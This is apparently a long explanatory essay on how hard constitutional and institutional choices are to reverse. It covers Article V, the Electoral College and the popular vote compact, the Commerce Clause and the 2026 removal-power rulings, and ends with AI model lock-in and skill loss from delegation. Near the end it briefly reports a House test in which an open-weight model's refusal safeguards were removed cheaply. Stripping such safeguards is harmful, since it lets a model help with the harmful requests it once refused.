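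Albert thinks that rankings based on the text miss most of what makes a constitution hard to amend. After the four amendments of 1913 to 1920, some members of Congress thought the Constitution had become too easy to change and wanted to make Article V stricter. Article V still has the same wording, but Albert now considers the Constitution "constructively unamendable", meaning that people can amend it in theory but not in practice. He mainly blames division between the parties, made worse by reverence for the document and long disuse of the procedure. He also cites Vicki Jackson's warning that the belief that amendment is impossible can be self-fulfilling.

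Tsebelis replies that unwritten influences like these make amendment easier in some countries and harder in others, so a study of many countries can treat them as random noise. He simulated this too, with deliberately large noise. With 100 countries, the regression estimated the effect of the rules almost exactly, but the rules explained only about 6% of the variation in amendment rates. Tsebelis and Albert could therefore both be right, because comparing many countries could show that rules matter even if one country's rules are little help in predicting how often it amends its constitution.

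American states amend their constitutions about five times as often as the nation amends its own, according to figures that Albert cites. The people are the same, so the gap is some evidence that amendment rules matter. Every state except Delaware sends amendments to the voters, and a simple majority is usually enough. But part of the gap exists because state constitutions often contain detailed provisions on taxes, debt and local government, which need more frequent revision than a statement of general principles.

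Article V in practice requires agreement between the parties, so the amendment rate depends heavily on how far apart they are. That would explain both the burst of amendments in the 1910s and the lack of them now. A country that could amend its constitution by simple majority would keep doing so even when its parties disagreed about nearly everything.

### The Electoral College

A proposed amendment can fail despite decades of majority support, as attempts to replace the Electoral College have. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, and the District of Columbia has three. Nearly every state gives all its electors to its statewide winner, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to become president. Because every state has two senators regardless of population, small states have more electors per person. Wyoming has one elector for every 192,000 people, while California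 has one for every 732,000.

Congress came closest to abolishing the Electoral College after the 1968 election, when a third candidate, George Wallace, won 46 electoral votes and might have denied everyone a majority. In September 1969 the House approved a national popular vote with 83% of the votes cast, and President Nixon supported it. Senators from small states and the South then kept the debate going to prevent a vote. A year later, a motion to end the debate failed with 54 votes to 36, six short of the required two-thirds. A second attempt fell five short.

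The amendment might have failed even if the Senate had passed it. In October 1969 the *New York Times* reported that 30 state legislatures were certain or likely to ratify it, but that 14 were opposed or leaning against it, one more than needed to block it.

Lack of public support has not been the main obstacle since then either. A 2024 Pew poll found 63% in favour of a national popular vote and 35% against (DeSilver and Gramlich, July 2026). A newer poll, Napolitan News Service's *Should We Drop the Electoral College?* (2026), found 59% in favour and 28% opposed when it first asked the question. But Pew found support of 80% among Democrats and 46% among Republicans, and Republicans won both of the recent elections in which the winner lost the popular vote. An amendment would need the votes of many politicians whose party has gained from the present system.

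Supporters have therefore tried to get the same result without an amendment. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member state promises to give its electors to whoever wins the most votes nationwide. The promise takes effect only when the members together have at least 270 electors, so no state has to risk going first. National Popular Vote (2026), the group that promotes the compact, counts 18 states and the District of Columbia as members, with 222 electors in total.

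The compact needs another 48 electoral votes. In November 2026 Democrats won full control of five states outside it: Pennsylvania (19 votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). The Associated Press's *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and any two of the other three would be enough, but Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Arizona and Nevada would leave the compact at 268, two votes short. If no state outside these five joins, the compact needs both Pennsylvania and Michigan, plus any two of the other three.

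The governor of Pennsylvania and the incoming governor of Wisconsin have spoken in favour of a change, but Arizona's governor declined to take a position and Michigan's incoming governor did not respond to the Associated Press. Control by one party does not guarantee agreement either. In 2019 Nevada's Democratic governor vetoed a bill to join the compact, saying it would reduce the influence of small states.

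If the compact reaches 270 electoral votes, opponents will almost certainly challenge it in court, probably by arguing that it needs the consent of Congress. It would be easier to undo than an amendment. A new legislative majority in a member state could repeal that state's law, although a withdrawal close to an election would not take effect until after the next president took office. If the total were slightly above 270, losing a single state could suspend the compact.

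### Jefferson's expiry date

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson proposed a more radical remedy, which was to let a constitution lapse after about 19 years. He wrote to James Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within that time, so the majority that had agreed to the constitution would no longer exist.

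Jefferson anticipated the objection that rules need no expiry date because later generations can repeal the ones they dislike. He thought repeal would be enough only if a majority could always get its way, and no government worked like that. Factions could capture a legislature, and every proposal had to get past checks. With an expiry date, the old rule ends if nobody can agree, instead of continuing.

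Madison replied in February 1790 that if all laws lapsed together, people would fight over what should replace them, and property would lose value as the date approached because nobody could be sure which rights would survive. He added that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens, and may fairly owe something for them. The debt from the War of Independence, for instance, had paid for a benefit that later generations would share. He also argued that people who don't repeal a law can reasonably be assumed to consent to it. In *The Federalist*, he had already argued that frequent appeals to the public would deprive the government of the "veneration" that comes with age.

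Madison seems to have been right about the psychology of veneration. Albert cites research finding that Americans who revere the Constitution are less likely to support amending it. Jefferson thought this reverence was a defect, and complained in 1816 that some people treated constitutions as too sacred to touch.

An expiry date would also give veto players a new source of leverage. If renewing the Constitution took 38 states, any 13 could threaten to let it lapse unless they got what they wanted. Jefferson's 1816 proposal largely avoids this problem because it asked only for an opportunity to revise the Constitution every 19 or 20 years. The old text would presumably stay in force if nobody agreed on a new one. Fourteen states now similarly ask their voters every 10 to 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention. Voters usually say no, which suggests that many of them accept an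 old constitution even when they have an easy way to start revising it.

By coincidence, 19 years is also the median lifespan of national constitutions, according to a 2009 estimate by Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. If the US Constitution had faced the same odds every year, its chance of lasting 237 years would have been about one in 5,700. In reality, the odds are not constant. Many short-lived constitutions also ended in coups or wars, so their turnover is a poor test of Jefferson's plan. Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend. The US Constitution is an exception, partly because courts and legislators have changed so much of how it works without changing the text.

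## How did American government change so much under a text that changed so little?

Courts, statutes or practice can alter how a constitution works while its text stays the same, a process called informal constitutional change. This is how Congress came to outlaw growing marijuana at home and racial discrimination in hotels, and, for most of the past century, to regulate business partly through commissioners whom the president could not freely dismiss. The US Constitution does not mention marijuana, hotels or trade commissions, and no formal amendment authorised any of these measures.

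### Layering, conversion and drift

Scholars of institutions used to be better at explaining why rules persist, or why they collapse in a revolution, than at explaining how they change slowly. Starting in the early 2000s, Kathleen Thelen, Wolfgang Streeck, Jacob Hacker and James Mahoney described several ways an institution can change a great deal without being replaced.

Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair competition, it kept the antitrust law of 1890 and let the Justice Department keep enforcing it.

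Conversion means putting old rules to new uses, as Congress did when it used its power over trade between states to ban racial discrimination.

Drift means leaving rules alone while the world changes. Every state has had two senators since 1789. In 1790 the largest state, Virginia, had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, Delaware. By 2020 California had 68 times as many as Wyoming. Nobody voted to make the Senate that unequal. Hacker developed the idea of drift from American social programmes that no longer covered the risks people faced. He stressed that drift often has defenders, who block any attempt to update the rules.

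Mahoney and Thelen argued that the kind of change depends on how easily opponents can veto a new rule and how much freedom people have in interpreting the old one. They expected conversion where opponents have little veto power and people have wide freedom to interpret. Conversion is possible under the Constitution despite its many veto players, because most of them can only block changes to its wording. A new interpretation needs five of the nine Supreme Court justices, and no state can veto it.

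### Steamboats, sugar and child labour

The Commerce Clause gives Congress power to regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States, and with the Indian Tribes". The Constitution does not define commerce.

The Supreme Court first interpreted the commerce clause in a dispute over steamboats. New York had granted a monopoly on steamboat traffic in its waters, and Aaron Ogden ran a ferry under it. Thomas Gibbons ran a rival boat from New Jersey under a federal licence. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) the Court ruled for Gibbons. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that commerce included navigation and that Congress's power did not stop at a state's border, though the power did not cover trade that was wholly inside one state and did not affect others. Steamboat companies, and later railways, could then build routes between states without fear of a local monopoly. Congress made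 little use of the power until 1887, when it set up a commission to regulate the railways.

Once Congress began to regulate industry more widely, the Court interpreted its power over commerce more narrowly. In 1895 the Court held that manufacturing was not commerce, so federal antitrust law could not stop one company from acquiring nearly all the country's sugar refineries. In 1918 it struck down a ban on shipping goods made with child labour, and in 1936 it struck down federal rules for coal mining. Manufacturers came to rely on lax state labour laws, and a state that tightened its own risked losing factories to its neighbours.

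Even in these decades the Court made exceptions. In 1914 it let the railway commission override freight rates inside Texas because they were diverting trade from Louisiana. The justices reasoned that Congress could regulate a local activity that had a close enough effect on trade between states, and this exception later became the general rule.

### Roscoe Filburn's wheat

During the Depression the Supreme Court struck down several of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal programmes. In February 1937 Roosevelt proposed adding as many as six justices. That April the Court upheld a federal law protecting trade unions, by five votes to four, and it soon accepted the kinds of economic regulation it had been rejecting. *Against Design* (Devins, Koppl and colleagues, 2015) attributes the change to Roosevelt's pressure on the swing justice, Owen Roberts. Historians still dispute this, partly because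 Roberts had privately voted to uphold a state minimum wage in December 1936, before anyone on the Court knew of the plan.

In 1941 the justices overruled the child labour decision, and a year later they decided *Wickard v. Filburn*. To keep wheat prices up, the government had limited how much each farmer could grow. Roscoe Filburn of Ohio was allowed to plant 11.1 acres but planted 23. The extra land yielded 239 bushels, and the penalty was 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11. Filburn said the wheat was for use on the farm and would never enter commerce.

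The Court upheld the penalty. A farmer who grows wheat for his own use doesn't buy any, and if many farmers did the same, demand and prices would fall. The justices therefore considered the combined effect of everyone who might do what Filburn did.

Very few activities fall outside a test like that. Even baking bread at home affects the bakery trade when all the households that do it are counted together. After 1942 the reach of federal economic law depended mostly on what Congress wanted to regulate. Farm price supports, the federal minimum wage, the officials who ran them and the businesses that had adjusted to them all came to depend on the new reading.

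### From motels to marijuana

When Congress set out to ban racial discrimination by private businesses in 1964, the obvious basis was the Fourteenth Amendment, which dates from just after the Civil War and guarantees equal protection of the laws. But in 1883 the Court had ruled that the amendment restrained state governments, not private businesses. Relying on it would have meant asking the justices to overrule that decision, whereas the commerce power had nearly 30 years of favourable precedents. The legal scholar Gerald Gunther urged the Justice Department to use the Fourteenth Amendment anyway, warning that using the commerce power would "pervert the meaning and purpose of the commerce clause".

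Congress gathered evidence that segregation discouraged black Americans from travelling and so reduced trade. The Court accepted this in two cases that year. The Heart of Atlanta Motel stood near several interstate highways, and most of its guests came from other states. Ollie's Barbecue, in Birmingham, Alabama, was a harder case because it served mainly local people, although nearly half the food it bought was meat from outside the state. The justices cited Filburn's case and said Congress needed only a "rational basis" for thinking that discrimination by such restaurants affected interstate trade.

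The growth of the commerce power is a legal example of increasing returns. Each time the courts upheld a law under that power, government lawyers gained another precedent, which made it a safer basis for the next law than any alternative.

One such law was the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules and restricts their manufacture and sale, as well as simple possession. Earlier federal drug laws had relied largely on the power to tax, but this one regulated drugs directly. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which enforces the act, had 1,470 agents and a budget of $75 million in 1973. By 2015 it had more than 5,000 agents and a budget of over $2 billion, about five times the original after adjusting for inflation. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that the act covered even marijuana that a patient grew at home for medical use. It relied on *Wickard*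 and cited both of the 1964 cases.

Devins and colleagues point out that this harmed black Americans in particular. Possessing five grams of crack cocaine brought a minimum of five years in prison, while the threshold for powder cocaine was a hundred times higher. About 90% of federal crack defendants were black. The commerce power, which Congress had used to open motels to black travellers in 1964, had since helped to imprison a great many black Americans. Congress reduced the ratio between the two thresholds to 18 to 1 in 2010.

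The 1964 cases probably did little to cause this reversal. *Wickard* already contained the reasoning that the drug laws needed, so the Court would very likely have upheld them anyway. The commerce power also explains only a small part of American imprisonment. According to Devins and colleagues, about half of some 220,000 federal prisoners were held for drug offences. Those drug offenders made up roughly 5% of the 2.3 million people behind bars nationwide. State governments, which don't need the Commerce Clause to ban a drug, held most of the rest.

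### What the later limits left alone

Since 1995 the Court has found some limits to the commerce power. It struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools in 1995 and part of the Violence Against Women Act in 2000. In 2012 five justices concluded that the power could not justify making people buy health insurance.

These decisions blocked new extensions of federal power but left in place what people had already built on earlier ones. None of them overruled *Wickard*, and *Raich* reaffirmed it after two of the three had been decided. Congress got around one of them in 1996 by passing the school gun ban again, this time covering only guns that had moved in or affected interstate commerce, which is nearly all guns. The insurance requirement survived in 2012 because a different majority upheld it as a tax.

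*Wickard* has an installed base, much as a railway gauge does. Overruling it would cast doubt on federal laws about discrimination, drugs, wages and pollution, on the agencies that enforce them, and on thousands of later judgments. Even a justice who thinks the reasoning was wrong therefore has some reason to leave it in place. Under stare decisis, the practice of following earlier decisions, justices deciding whether to abandon a precedent consider, among other things, how far people have relied on it, which is very close to considering the switching cost.

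### Uses that nobody could have listed

Devins and colleagues cite the Commerce Clause as evidence that nobody can design the long-run effects of a constitution. They define design as planning to reach a set goal under known constraints. A bridge designer can list beforehand what will matter, such as traffic, wind and the strength of steel, but someone drafting a constitution can't, because other people will find new uses for its rules. Each new use then changes the circumstances in which people look for the next one.

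The argument is based on an idea from biology, that a feature that evolved for one function often takes on another. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any of them flew. A biologist who had seen only those early feathers could not have listed everything feathers would later do.

This is a stronger claim than saying the future is uncertain. Nobody could predict which side of the road the drivers on Arthur's island would choose, but there were only two sides, so an observer could give odds. Devins and colleagues hold that the drafters of 1787 could not even have listed the possible outcomes. Without such a list, nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes or work out which rule has the best expected result.

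Their other main example concerns criminal trials. Courts gave defendants more procedural protection, and legislators responded by writing broader and more detailed criminal laws. Long minimum sentences then gave prosecutors so much leverage that about 95% of federal defendants plead guilty and never have a trial in which to use the protections. However, high crime rates also made voters want harsher laws, so it is hard to say how much of the legislation was a response to the courts.

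Devins and colleagues concede in a footnote that the argument applies to itself, since they can't know what people will do with their theory.

### Calabresi's reply

In *Friedrich A. Hayek, the U.S. Constitution, and Institutional Design*, published in the same law journal, Calabresi (2016) objects that they studied only the vague parts of the Constitution. The economist Friedrich Hayek had distinguished planned orders, such as an army, from spontaneous ones, such as a language, which has rules but nobody in charge. Calabresi considers the Constitution a planned order with small spontaneous ones growing inside it. Its specific rules still operate as written. Each state has two senators, a president must be at least 35, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Only open-ended phrases, such as those about commerce and due process, have acquired meanings that nobody planned. He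 thinks the drafters kept these phrases general so that the document would last.

Informal change tends to happen where the Constitution's wording is broad rather than precise. The minimum age of 35 for presidents has kept its meaning, while "commerce" has had at least three. The precise provisions are also evidence against the broadest form of the case against design. Presidential elections have been held every four years for more than two centuries, as the drafters intended.

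But these features don't work exactly as they did in 1789, as Calabresi says they do. He particularly admires the requirement that a popular movement win elections for the House, the Senate and the presidency over six years. State legislatures chose most senators until 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters. The drafters also expected presidential electors to use their own judgment, but parties soon made them a formality. Even an unchanged rule can have a new effect, as drift in the Senate shows.

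Drafters can therefore control what a precise rule requires for a very long time, but they have much less control over its effects. Devins and colleagues are right about effects, but they weaken their own conclusion by recommending institutions with more redundancy and diversity, because deliberately building those in is itself design.

### The commission that lost its protection

The independent agencies grew up in the same years as the modern commerce power. They have fared much worse.

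The Constitution specifies how presidents appoint officials but, apart from impeachment, has no rule for dismissing them. In 1933 Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt.

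New Dealers saw the ruling as a defeat, but they found a use for it within weeks, when the House added the same protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, one of the New Deal's most important agencies, as Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounts in her dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In the year of the ruling, Congress also reaffirmed the protection of the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and it later passed dozens of laws creating similar bodies. The episode is a strong example of the thesis of *Against Design*.

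The 1935 ruling was vulnerable because it upheld the protection on the ground that the FTC merely assisted Congress and the courts and used none of the president's executive power. Congress then kept adding to the FTC's duties, and the agency looked less and less like the one the Court had described. It now administers about 80 statutes, writes binding rules and sues companies, and in 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment involving Amazon. The *Slaughter* majority goes further and says that the FTC already held executive power in 1935.

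The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes how courts first applied the precedent broadly and then narrowed it. In 2010 and 2020, the justices refused to extend it to new kinds of agencies. Up to that point, they treated it much as they had treated *Wickard*.

In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court let her dismissal take effect while it considered the case. By November the Court had let dismissals of members of protected boards take effect three times that year, according to *Congress Must Stand Up to the Supreme Court’s Attacks on Independent Agencies* (2025). On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump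 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

The Court overturned the precedent despite ninety years of reliance on it. Sotomayor argued that Congress had relied on the Court's promise when it built much of the modern government. Chief Justice John Roberts replied for the majority that Congress had no legitimate claim to rely on a power that belonged to the president. He compared the reliance argument to "adverse possession", the rule that can make a squatter the owner of land after enough years. Sotomayor thought this reversed the purpose of stare decisis, which is to keep some decisions in place even when later judges think they are mistaken.

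The two sides also disagreed about what the precedents meant. Judges can convert a precedent to new uses, just as they can a clause. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court had upheld similar protection for prosecutors who investigate high officials. Roberts cited *Morrison* as proof that the Court had long ago abandoned the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), while Sotomayor said *Morrison* had applied and expanded that reasoning. *A President Unbound*, in the *California Law Review*, points out that the *Morrison* opinion drew on *Humphrey's Executor* for support.

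### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, the Court refused, by five votes to four, to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board over allegations of mortgage fraud. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow because it rested on the failure to give Cook a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) interprets it as holding that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional. Either way, the justices did not settle what would count as sufficient cause, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes.

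Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The majority in Cook's case relied on the statute's wording and a long American tradition of shielding central banks from politics. Kavanaugh also warned that uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilise the economy. Concern about disruption probably mattered here in a way that it did not for the FTC.

The disruption that overruling a case would cause may also explain why *Wickard* has outlasted *Humphrey's Executor*. Overruling *Wickard* would put whole laws at risk. In Slaughter's case, the justices could strike one clause and leave the FTC and its 80 statutes in place, much as an engineer replaces one module of a program.

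Sotomayor's dissent argues, in effect, that other parts of the agencies' design depended on the clause. Congress had required many commissions to include members of both parties, but a president who can fire any commissioner can remove the other party's members. Long fixed terms also mean little if the president can end them at any time. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, adds that a president can now fire enough commissioners to leave an agency without the quorum it needs to act, and that companies have new grounds for challenging agencies even where nobody has been fired.

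The Court was more careful with existing arrangements when it overruled another precedent on agency power in 2024. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court required judges to decide the meaning for themselves, but it left in place the many earlier judgments that had upheld agency actions under the old approach.

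The rulings of 2024 and 2026 moved the power to interpret statutes from agencies to judges and gave the president control of most commissions. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in Slaughter's case, noted that presidents now control the law-making and judicial powers that Congress had given to agencies it expected to be independent. He wants the Court to return those powers to Congress and the courts, so more changes may follow.

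### Would an amendment have made the difference?

The legal scholar David Strauss argued in 2001 that constitutional amendments have been largely irrelevant since the early republic. In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment giving it the power to regulate child labour. Too few states ratified it, but the Supreme Court allowed Congress the same power in 1941. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but Southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Strauss concluded that lasting change comes from shifts in society, with or without an amendment. He accepted that amendments are useful for settling details, such as who takes over when a president is disabled.

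Griffin (2023), in *Why Amendment "Difficulty" Matters*, accepts that most change has happened without amending the text, but thinks this has harmed the country. In the early nineteenth century, politicians who wanted federal roads and canals avoided asking for an amendment, because they would have been conceding that their plans were unconstitutional and casting doubt on other powers they were already using. The New Deal also bypassed the amendment process. Many conservatives never accepted it as legitimate, because the country had not debated and adopted it by the one procedure they recognised. Griffin warned in January 2023 that doctrines supporting the agencies were in danger at the Supreme Court, and the Court has since overruled two of them.

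Roosevelt had the votes to propose an amendment in 1937, when Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in both houses. He said in a radio address that he would not try because a small minority could block ratification, and even if the amendment passed, its meaning would depend on the justices who interpreted it.

The point about interpretation supports Strauss, but it applies much better to vague language than to precise language. An amendment that expressly let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal would have left the justices very little room for interpretation in 2026, so Griffin's argument is stronger on that question. The commerce power is better evidence for Strauss, because it has lasted almost 90 years in its modern form without any amendment. An informal change can be secure for a long time, but that depends on how many justices want to reverse it and how much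 disruption a reversal would cause.

### The easiest place to make a change

People who can't change a rule in one place tend to try another where they need less agreement. In American government the differences are very large:

| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Amend the Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states |
| Pass a law over the president's veto | Two-thirds of both houses |
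| Pass an ordinary law | A majority of the House, usually 60 senators, and the president |
| Appoint a Supreme Court justice | The president and a majority of the Senate |
| Give a clause a new meaning | Five justices, once a suitable case reaches them |
| Dismiss an FTC commissioner, since June 2026 | The president |

Because the Constitution is so hard to amend, the easiest way to change it is through the Court, which makes seats there extremely valuable. A president and 51 senators can appoint someone who may cast a deciding vote 30 years later. In the Federal Reserve case, one different vote would have changed the result.

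Such transfers of power are also easier to make than to undo. If the Court hands a power to the president, Congress can try to limit it by statute, but the president can veto the statute. Sotomayor's dissent cites Roberts's own discussion of this problem in a 2026 tariff case. Overriding the veto takes as large a majority in Congress as proposing an amendment. And a statute can't restore the FTC's protection, because the Court has held it unconstitutional. Congress could only reduce the commission's powers.

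Griffin favors making formal amendment easier, so that Congress and the public would decide more of these questions. Any change to the amendment procedure would first have to pass under the current one.

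## Which choices about AI are already hard to reverse?

People have used AI chatbots in large numbers only since late 2022, so little about them has had time to become as hard to change as a railway gauge. But a deployed AI system includes the model, the software around it, the people who have learned to work with it, the data centres that run it and the rules that govern it, and these parts change at different speeds. A company can sometimes replace a model almost at once, while some contracts for computing power run until 2045. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, nobody can undo the release.

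### Models inside products

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese AI models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

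In their warning about Chinese AI, the chairmen write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". They also write that foreign technology in general, once established, will take several years to remove and cost taxpayers billions, but their examples are Huawei, ZTE and the drone maker DJI. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) applies this broader claim to Chinese AI models.

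The evidence from companies fits the shorter estimate. The food delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash expected to need six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash had some reason to understate its dependence, but its estimate would have to be badly wrong for the comparison with Huawei to hold.

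An embedded model takes longer to replace because programmers have adjusted their instructions to get good responses from that particular model, and other programs depend on its answers having a certain form. A new model may be better on average but still phrase a refund decision in a way that the next program can't read. This is Hyrum's law again, but harder to deal with because nobody can list everything a language model might do, so most of the work of replacing one is testing.

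Finding the models may be a bigger problem than replacing them. A radio on a mast is expensive to replace but easy to find, whereas a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside a product it sells. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Spending records don't help much either. Airbnb uses customised Chinese models to help with about 80,000 customer exchanges a day but has paid no Chinese developer. The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. This would make it much quicker to remove a model later, whether or not their fears about China are justified.

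### Weights that anyone can copy

Airbnb pays nothing because these models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights, a set of files, for anyone to download. Someone who has the files can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer. The developer can't turn the model off and has no list of who holds a copy. If the developer deletes the original, the copies still work. A court could order a company to delete its copy, but it would struggle to check that no other copy remained, and the order would not apply to people in other countries.

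Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't correct their copies. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and people can remove the safeguards from the old one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a House report describes a test on the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model at first refused about 95% of harmful requests, but after modifications costing an estimated $4,400, it refused only 3% to 6%.

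For a business, however, this permanence protects against lock-in. A company that rents a model online loses it when the supplier withdraws it, whereas a downloaded model keeps working even if the developer changes its terms. The protection weakens as the model ages, because a company that needs each new version still depends on the developer. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the chairmen say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

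*Bot Mutiny* also gives the report's figure that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) likewise argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial strength. These claims of increasing returns are plausible because each developer who adapts a model leaves behind tools and advice that help the next one. But the existence of a strategy to retain customers doesn't show that it works, and download counts include both companies that rely on a model and students who tried it once.

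### Companies that use several models

DoorDash is good evidence that companies can easily switch AI models. ComplexDiscovery reports that in July 2026 DoorDash's AI code reviewer was sending simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder tasks to Anthropic's Fable 5. In DoorDash's own tests, this pairing did better and cost less than the two older Anthropic models it was using at the time. Fortune (2026) describes other consumer companies turning to Chinese models as their AI bills rose. A market where customers leave for a better price is very different from the locked-in market Arthur describes.

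Switching AI suppliers is technically simple, partly because suppliers have copied one another's interfaces. Many accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular, so a company's programmer may need to change only a web address and the model name. The new model then has to pass the company's tests, which takes longer.

People who argue that companies are not locked in to AI models often cite a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It found that 37% of large companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. The sample is small, the firm invests in AI companies, and the survey is more than a year old. It also didn't count suppliers or measure how easily a company could replace any one model. A company that uses one model for coding and another for customer service may depend on both and be unable to substitute one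 for the other.

The same survey found that switching was becoming harder as companies gave AI longer tasks with many steps. If a task has 20 steps and a new model handles each correctly 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only 82% of the time. The company may have to adjust the instructions for every step before the new model does as well as the old one. Another 2025 survey, by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, found that only 11% of respondents had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo invests in Anthropic, but that gives it no obvious reason to understate switching.

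### Skills that fade with delegation

A company that can easily switch AI models may still find it hard to work without any. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) argues that this is because people who rely on AI get less practice. Their argument is mathematical, and they have not fitted it to measurements of real workers.

The model tracks a person's skill at a kind of task when working alone, and delegation, the share of those tasks the person hands to an AI. Both range from 0 to 1. Skill rises with practice and falls with disuse.

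Suppose first that a person always delegates the same share of tasks, p. Their skill then settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Huang and Vishnoi's default value of Δ = 2, a person who delegates 10% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.82, and one who delegates half ends up at 0.33. Their final skill doesn't depend on their starting skill, so the process isn't path dependent.

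Two stable outcomes appear when people adjust their delegation to results. If the AI does better than they do, they delegate more, and if it does worse, they delegate less. Consider a person with a skill of 0.5 using an AI that is equally good:

| Share delegated at the start | Pull upwards from practice | Pull downwards from disuse | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.25 | Skill rises above the AI's, so the person delegates less |
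| 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | Nothing changes |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.40 | Skill falls below the AI's, so the person delegates more |

Each change reinforces itself. The first person eventually becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, while the third loses the skill and delegates everything. Two people with the same ability and the same AI can end up at opposite extremes because one relied on the AI slightly more at first.

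A more capable AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the tipping point for the same person drops from 33% to 11% or less. The person now has to improve much further before their own work looks better than the AI's, and they keep delegating more until then. Beginners are most at risk because they start furthest behind.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually do worse than if they had never used it, even though their work improves at first. This result depends on the strong assumption that a person who practises without AI always becomes perfect eventually, while the AI stays imperfect. If an AI were permanently better than any human could become, delegating everything would give the best results, and the lost skill would matter only when the AI was wrong or unavailable.

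The complete loss of skill is also an extreme case. In one variation, people learn by studying the AI's work. If they learn from it as strongly as they forget through disuse, they still delegate everything but end up with half of the AI's skill instead of none.

For the first step of the argument, Huang and Vishnoi cite experiments on writing, programming and mathematics in which people did better with AI but remembered less or scored lower once it was removed. The model also predicts that people separate into two groups over the long run. None of these experiments establishes that, but researchers could test it by repeatedly measuring the same people's skill and how much they delegate to AI.

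If the prediction is right, lost skill will make AI systems harder to replace over time, even if nobody intends it. Software development may be an early case. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that the more AI shapes how people produce software, the more power lies with whoever controls the systems and knowledge needed to produce it. AI agents also leave different records from human programmers, because they often overwrite or discard their plans and early drafts. A team that wanted to take over the code without AI could lack both practice and documentation.

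### Habits that settle in five sessions

The best data on habits is about something much less serious, how people phrase their requests. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 conversations between 7,955 people and a chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. They separated what each person asked for from how they asked, so "please write a poem" and "please fix this code" are different tasks in the same phrasing.

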